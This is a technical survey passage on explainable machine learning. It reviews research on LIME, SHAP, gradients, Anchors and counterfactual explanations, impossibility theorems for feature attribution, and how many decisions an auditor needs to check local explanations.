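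Lopardo and colleagues conclude that LIME and gradient methods are more informative than attention weights, which also holds under the corrected formula. Their own formula looked accurate on a negative film review of 99 tokens. Over the whole test set, the distance between the predicted and actual coefficient vectors averaged 0.808, which is hard to judge without knowing the vectors' lengths.

They have no formula for deeper models, where approximation errors can build up from layer to layer. They trained a transformer with six layers and six heads and, for one review, compared LIME's coefficients with the average attention in the first layer. The correlation was −0.42, or 0.67 using the coefficients' absolute values. A single review is too little evidence to extend the one-layer results to deeper models.

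### Linear and tree models that make the same decisions

Another way to carry over the linear results would be to train a linear model that makes the same decisions as a complex one, and explain the linear model instead. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) argues that this fails because linear models, unlike trees, cannot represent interactions between features. The study trained four kinds of tree ensemble and a logistic regression on 24 tabular datasets, and compared their SHAP values on test cases where all five models predicted the same class. The average rank correlation was 0.68 between two tree ensembles and 0.42 between a tree ensemble and the regression.

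An accompanying theorem states that the gap persists with unlimited data if the true relationship contains an interaction, and disappears if it doesn't. But under the theorem's definition, two models are equivalent if they predict the same class labels, even if their outputs differ. Shapley values for a fixed reference distribution depend only on the model's outputs, so a tree and a linear model with identical outputs would have identical values. The disagreement must therefore come from differences in output that don't change the predicted label.

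Such differences can arise without interactions. The earlier logistic regression with weights 2 and 9 and an intercept of −4 predicts class 1 exactly when the second feature is 1, so a tree that checks only that feature gives the same label for every input. For the input (1, 1), the regression's log-odds attributions are 1.0 and 0.9, and the tree's are 0 and 0.1, so the top feature changes although neither model contains an interaction. The proof also wrongly assumes that a model without interactions is linear. A tree that uses only age has no interactions, but it can fit a risk that is lowest at age 50 and rises on both sides, which a linear model can't.

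The experiment that Thackshanaramana regards as central is weaker evidence than it appears. On identical training data, two XGBoost models with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000, while XGBoost and logistic regression had a correlation of 0.369. But with its default settings, XGBoost uses every row and column, so changing the seed produces an identical model. Pairs of different tree methods give a fairer baseline, and their correlations in the main study ranged from 0.59 to 0.73.

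Part of the remaining gap may come from the study's use of TreeSHAP for the trees and Kernel SHAP for the regression. With LIME, which treated all the models alike, the gap on five datasets was only 0.08, compared with 0.26 for SHAP. The evidence that interactions are the cause is indirect. On a dataset of 4 features, 12% of pairs had a correlation below 0.5, compared with 61% on a dataset of 856 features. But ranking 856 features, many nearly irrelevant, would produce low correlations even without interactions.

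The practical finding still holds despite these objections. For 200 people in a census dataset whom XGBoost and logistic regression classified identically, the three most important features differed in 99.5% of cases. XGBoost mostly relied on marital status, relationship and occupation, and the regression on education, sex and age. Several of these features are correlated, so the two models may be getting much of the same information from different columns. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would flag the regression and not XGBoost, but this would be correct only as a description of how each model works.

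Thackshanaramana proposes comparing several models' explanations of the same case and trusting those that agree. When the average correlation among four models was above 0.7, a fifth model agreed with them 89% of the time, compared with 34% when the correlation was below 0.5. The thresholds come from the same datasets as these results. Agreement among models is also evidence about the data, not about whether any one explanation is faithful.

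These tests cover nothing close to current language models. Thackshanaramana calls large language models and transformers the most important open direction, and suspects, without evidence, that the disagreement extends to them.

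## Impossibility theorems for attribution on richer models

A user can recover the weights of a linear score from its Shapley values. The five-feature input has Shapley values (2.5, −0.5, 1.5, 1, −0.5), and its features differ from their coin-flip averages by (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Dividing each Shapley value by the corresponding difference gives the weights, (5, 1, −3, 2, −1). The input's score of 1 then gives the intercept, so the user can predict the score of any other input.

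*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, by Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim, proves that no calculation like this one works if the model can be a neural network of moderate size. The theorem covers every method that is complete and handles an additive model one feature at a time, including integrated gradients and SHAP. The paper appeared online in December 2022 and in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024.

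### Two models with the same attribution

Suppose a loan applicant wants to determine, using only the attributions, whether a slightly higher credit score would raise the predicted chance of approval. Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a statistical test between two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with the feature near the input or that it falls. The test can be any rule, possibly randomized, that turns attributions into an answer. Its specificity is the probability that it answers "rises" when the output rises, and its sensitivity is the probability that it answers "falls" when the output falls. Both are worst cases over all models the user considers possible.

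Guessing always gives a specificity and a sensitivity that add up to 1. A coin flip scores 0.5 on both, and always answering "falls" gives a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. According to the theorem, no test based on attributions can make the sum exceed 1.

The theorem requires that the reference distribution sometimes produce values outside the range in question. It also requires that the model class include models that behave in either of the two ways near the input and follow straight lines further away. ReLU networks meet this second condition because they can represent any continuous piecewise linear function. The theorem applies to numerical features, not yes/no features, which have too few values to separate "near" from "further away".

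The construction needs only one feature. The input is 0.1, the reference values are uniform between −1 and 1, and the question concerns the range from −0.1 to 0.3. The first model has slope 1 across this range and equals 0 at the input. It stays flat to the right of 0.3, and to the left of −0.1 it follows another straight line, whose slope we can choose freely.

By completeness, the attribution is the output at the input minus the average output. The output at the input is 0, so the attribution depends only on the average. A steep drop in the graph on the far left lowers the average and raises the attribution. With a slope of 4.84 on the left, the attribution is exactly 1. A second model can have slope −1 near the input and still have an attribution of 1 if its slope on the left is 5.04.

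| Slope near the input | Left slope for attribution 1 | Left slope for attribution 0 | Left slope for attribution −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.84 | −0.10 | −5.04 |
| 0 | 4.94 | 0 | −4.94 |
| −1 | 5.04 | 0.10 | −4.84 |

Any local behaviour is therefore compatible with any attribution. A test given an attribution of 1 must output "falls" with the same probability q for the rising and the falling model. Its specificity is at most 1 − q and its sensitivity at most q, so their sum is at most 1. Knowing the prediction wouldn't help, because all the models in the table have the same output at the input. The same calculation holds with more features if the models don't depend on them.

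A linear model avoids this problem because its slope on the far left is the same as its slope at the input. In this example, its attribution is 0.1w, so an attribution of 1 means a weight of 10. When a feature is at its average, however, w_j (x_j − μ_j) is 0 for every weight, so an applicant with an average income can't tell from the Shapley value whether the model ignores income or depends on it heavily.

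Even on a linear model, the sign of an attribution does not show which way to change a feature. Feature 3 of the five-feature input has a Shapley value of 1.5 but a weight of −3, so raising it lowers the score. To know the direction, the user also needs to know whether the feature is above or below its average.

For very small changes to the input, the gradient does better than complete methods. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, over a small enough range, the gradient can always distinguish a model that is nearly flat at the input from one that is not. Complete methods can fail at this however small the range, because they also depend on the model's outputs at distant reference points.

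Fokkema et al. (2023) prove that no single attribution method can always point to a change that helps the user and also vary smoothly with the input. Suppose a model approves applicants when some feature is below −1 or above 1, and applicants can change that feature by up to 1.2. To be approved, an applicant at −0.5 must decrease it and one at 0.5 must increase it. An attribution that changes smoothly from negative to positive must be 0 somewhere in between, where it recommends nothing although a change would help. The conflict can't arise for a linear model, because the helpful direction is the same for everyone.

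### Tests on trained networks

To see whether the problem occurs in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks with different random seeds on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 test inputs per dataset, they moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the outputs. They then tested the attributions as predictors of whether raising the feature raised the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it.

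SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all cases. Gradients, SmoothGrad and a version of LIME without bins did much better on some of the tabular tasks. On images, no method clearly beat chance.

The first task is a weaker test of the theorem than it seems. The researchers predicted a rise in the output whenever the attribution exceeded some threshold. If a feature's values are symmetric around the average, SHAP would also perform at chance under this rule on a linear model, because w_j (x_j − μ_j) is negative as often as positive even when the weight is positive. Yet a user who divided the attribution by x_j − μ_j would be right every time. Integrated gradients would do well on a linear model if the reference set every feature to its minimum, since x_j − x′_j would then never be negative. Bilodeau and colleagues found that this reference generally worked better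 than one at the average.

The second task used the absolute size of the attribution. This rule would beat chance on a linear model, where larger weights tend to produce larger attributions. The near-chance results on this task are therefore better evidence that SHAP and integrated gradients describe the local behaviour of trained networks poorly.

### Running the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. If an applicant wants to know whether an extra $5,000 of income would change the decision, the bank can enter the higher income and look at the output.

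Answering a question about a whole range of values takes more runs, and is possible only if the output cannot change arbitrarily fast. Otherwise, a narrow spike could lie between any two tested values. Suppose the output changes by at most 1 per unit of the feature, and the user wants to detect a rise of 0.01 somewhere in a range of width 0.05. A peak of that height spreads at least 0.01 to each side, so it covers 40% of the range. One random value has a 40% chance of hitting it, and five random values have a 92% chance.

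If ten features can change together, the peak may cover only 0.4^10 of the possible combinations, about one in 9,500. Finding it with 90% probability takes about 22,000 runs, close to the 20,000 that Bilodeau and colleagues report. However, their formula doesn't account for peaks at the edge of the range, where half of the peak lies outside the range. With one feature, finding such a peak takes 11 runs instead of five. With ten features, a peak in a corner covers about one combination in ten million, and finding it takes about 22 million runs.

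They also prove that any method that relies on running the model needs a number of runs that grows exponentially with the number of features, unless the user knows more about the model. A linear model needs only one more run than it has features. With five features, six runs determine the whole model, one on the input and one with each feature flipped.

### What an explanation rules out

A broader theory covers gradients, SHAP, Anchors and counterfactual explanations. Günther, Szabados and colleagues published it in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* and revised their central definition in November 2026. Under the new definition, one can decide whether an explanation is informative in four steps:

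1. Start with all the models that the user considers possible, such as every decision tree of depth at most 5.
2. Keep the models that give the observed prediction.
3. Of these, keep the models for which the observed explanation would also be valid.
4. Draw a finite random sample of other inputs. The explanation is informative if, with positive probability, some set of outputs on the sample was possible after step 2 but is impossible after step 3.

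An explanation can rule out some models without being informative. The gradient of a decision tree is 0 at almost every input, so observing a gradient of 0 rules out only trees that split exactly at the input's values. Moving such a split slightly gives a tree with the same outputs on the sample, so the user has learned nothing about other inputs.

For the five-feature model, the prediction alone leaves infinitely many possible linear scores. The gradient, the Shapley values, and the nearest counterfactual each narrow these to one. The nearest counterfactual is the closest input on the decision boundary if fractions are allowed. It differs from the original input by −w/40, so the direction of this difference gives the weights up to scale, and the original input's score of 1 fixes the scale. The sufficient reason {1, 3, 4} reveals less, because it only rules out models that would assign class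 0 to at least one of the four inputs that match it.

For richer model classes, whether an explanation is informative depends on what else the user knows about the model. The table gives the main results for numerical data.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions, even with a bounded gradient | Functions whose gradient is bounded and changes at a limited rate |
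| SHAP, independent sampling | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchors, precision below 1 | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchors, precision exactly 1 | – | Trees of any depth |
| Some input with the opposite decision | Trees of any depth, continuous functions | Trees of limited depth |
| The nearest input with the opposite decision | – | Trees of any depth, continuous functions |

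The proofs of the negative results all start with any model that gives the right prediction and change it on a region so small that it contains none of the sampled inputs, until the model also matches the explanation. This construction fails for a rule with a precision of exactly 1, because the rule fixes the decision throughout a region that the sample can reach. The nearest counterfactual likewise fixes the decision for every input closer to the original than it is. In practice, however, software searches for counterfactuals heuristically and cannot guarantee that it has found the nearest one.

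The gradient result holds even for models that are almost linear. Adding 0.001 · sin(5000t) to a score, where t is the difference between a feature's value and its value in the input, changes the score by at most 0.001 but raises the gradient at the input by 5. If a linear model's weight on the feature is 5, adding this term makes the gradient at the input 10, and subtracting it makes the gradient 0.

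Such ripples have little effect on Shapley values because these average over many inputs. If a model stays within 0.001 of a linear score everywhere, each of its Shapley values is within 0.002 of the linear score's. For a feature that is 0.5 above its average, the Shapley value therefore determines the linear weight to within 0.004.

SHAP is uninformative for additive models whose terms are deep trees, although it reports each feature's term exactly, relative to its average. A correct value for the effect of being 50 years old does not limit the model's output at 49 or 51, whereas in a linear model the effect at one age determines the effect at every other age.

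### Restoring information

A user can learn more from an explanation if the provider also states a limit on the model's complexity. For gradients, the useful limit is on how fast the gradient changes, which also determines how far a linear approximation stays accurate. Günther and colleagues prove that a gradient is informative if it comes with a radius and a bound on its rate of change within that radius.

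Suppose the output rises by 0.02 per $1,000 at the applicant's current income, and this slope changes by at most 0.001 for each $1,000 change in income within $10,000 of that level. A $5,000 raise then increases the output by 0.1, plus or minus 0.0125. Without the bound on how fast the slope changes, the slope alone doesn't guarantee anything about the effect of a particular raise.

Giving more explanations does not remove the need for such a limit. Günther and colleagues prove that the negative results for single explanations also hold for any finite number of explanations, provided that any anchors among them do not overlap.

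Their definition is lenient in one respect, because an explanation counts as informative even if it rules out only a single set of outputs, on samples that are very unlikely to be drawn. In the proof for trees of limited depth, the sample must be large enough to use up all the leaves. A tree of depth 20 can have more than a million leaves, so the explanation may rule out almost nothing that a user would notice. Günther and colleagues call informativeness necessary but not sufficient, and leave the question of how much information an explanation carries to future work.

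In another respect, the definition is strict, because under it only what the user can rule out with certainty counts. An Anchors rule with a precision of 0.95 is uninformative by this standard, because for any ten matching applicants, some deep tree has this precision and still reverses the decision for all ten. But a bank's model exists before the applicants arrive. If they come from the distribution used to measure the precision, the chance that this model reverses the decision for all ten is 0.05^10, or about one in ten trillion. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that users might rule out models with high probability instead of certainty, and they leave this extension open too.

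### How many explanations an auditor needs

The explanations discussed so far have been honest. A company could instead invent explanations to hide its real reasons, and outsiders might try to detect this by comparing many explanations with many decisions. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) gives the number of decisions they would need.

In this framework, an explanation consists of a region around the input and a simple classifier that is supposed to match the model there. For Anchors, the region contains all inputs that satisfy the rule, and the classifier always returns the same class. The local loss is the share of inputs in the region on which the classifier and the model disagree. The auditor wants to estimate how many explanations have a local loss above some limit, such as 10%, using only a random sample of inputs with their decisions and explanations.

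To check an explanation, the auditor needs other inputs that fall in its region. Confirming a precision of 95% takes at least 59 such inputs, the same minimum as for perturbed copies in the Anchors software. If a rule applies to one applicant in 1,000, the auditor needs about 59,000 decisions to find 59 matching applicants.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that pooling weak evidence about many explanations does not help the auditor much. Let λ be the locality, the share of the data in the smallest region. For any auditor, there are a model and a set of explanations for which the auditor's estimate is wrong with probability at least 1/3 unless the number of decisions exceeds roughly 1/λ. A second theorem gives an auditor that succeeds with a number of decisions that also grows as 1/λ.

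Pooling fails because it gives only the average error, while the auditor needs to know how errors are distributed across explanations. With one extra input per region, an auditor can find that the explanations are wrong 10% of the time on average, but can't tell whether every explanation is wrong on 10% of its region or a tenth of them are wrong throughout their regions. That takes several inputs in the same region. Estimating only the average would take far fewer decisions. If every region covers one input in 10,000, then 1,000 decisions contain about 100 cases in which one input falls in another's region.

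In high dimensions, the regions can be very small. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe data spread evenly over three nested spheres of nearly equal radius, where the model assigns one class to the middle sphere and the other to the inner and outer spheres. At a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation on a ball either is wrong on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. For 30 features, that is about one input in 69 trillion.

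*Learning Conditional Averages* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for Anchors from a more general learning problem.

For a linear model, the difficulty does not arise if the company gives the weights and intercept as its explanation. The region is then the whole input space, so the auditor can test the explanation on any decision. If 59 random decisions all agree with it, the auditor can be 95% confident that it matches at least 95% of the model's decisions.

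Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors of complex models need more access to them. An auditor who can run the model on chosen inputs doesn't have to wait for applicants to fall in a region. If the auditor can draw realistic inputs that satisfy a rule, 59 are enough to test it, however rare such applicants are. These bounds don't apply to Shapley values, which come with neither a region nor a classifier.

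Different methods explain the same prediction differently, and a provider can choose among them, so the need for an audit depends on the provider's motives. A speaker quoted in *Explainable AI works, but only when we don't need it* (2023), a blog post about a talk, saw little value in trying to guarantee good explanations when the provider benefits from bad ones.

### Are the worst cases rare?

One objection to all these theorems is that they concern the worst models in a class, which training may rarely produce. Bilodeau and colleagues respond with a result about averages over simple models such as ax² − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They explain the output at x = 1.

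Suppose that the reference values average 0 and their squares average 0.64. The attribution is then 0.36a − 1, and the slope at the input is 2a − 1. The two have opposite signs whenever a lies between 0.5 and 2.78, which happens for 31% of the models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the share is always above a quarter when the average of the squares is between 1/2 and 1. (Their statement omits the condition that the reference values average 0. With a constant reference of 0.8, the signs disagree for only about 2% of the models.)

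This result shows that inferring the direction of a feature's effect from the sign of its attribution often fails, even without an adversary. The attribution may still contain enough information to find the slope. A user who knew that the model had the form ax² − x could calculate a from the attribution and then the exact slope, as with a linear model.

Other studies of ordinary models compare explanations across models. *The Attribution Impossibility* reports that, for 68% of 77 public datasets, retraining the model changed which feature was most important. Thackshanaramana found that feature importance differs between accurate models of different types. But each explanation could still be correct about its own model, so neither finding shows how often attributions mislead users about the model they explain. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this directly on trained networks, and their results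 suggest that failures are common, at least for networks and local questions.

Another reply is that attributions were not designed for the tasks in the theorems. A Shapley value compares an input with a reference population, so it can correctly explain why an applicant's score is below average without predicting how a small raise would change it. This defends the mathematics well, but people do use the values for other purposes. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results.

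*Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, a machine learning newsletter post, criticises "explainability perfectionism", the view that nobody should rely on XAI methods until researchers have defined exactly what they measure. Günther and colleagues partly agree. They consider explanations useful for exploring data or debugging code, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm, and object mainly to using them in high-stakes decisions.

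*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) examines the common practice of dropping features whose average absolute SHAP value is small. For a linear score, this average is |w_j| times the feature's average distance from its mean. If it is 0, either the weight is 0 or the feature never varies, so dropping the feature is safe.

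On richer models, a feature can have a SHAP value of 0 for every applicant and still affect the output. Suppose a lender records the same fact twice, as x_1 and x_2, which always agree and are −1 or 1 with equal probability. The model returns x_2, plus 1 if the two records differ. With independent sampling, x_1 gets a SHAP value of 0 for every applicant because the effects of the mismatched combinations cancel. The lender can safely drop x_1 as long as the records agree, but an applicant with a clerical error in x_1 would get a score 1 point higher.
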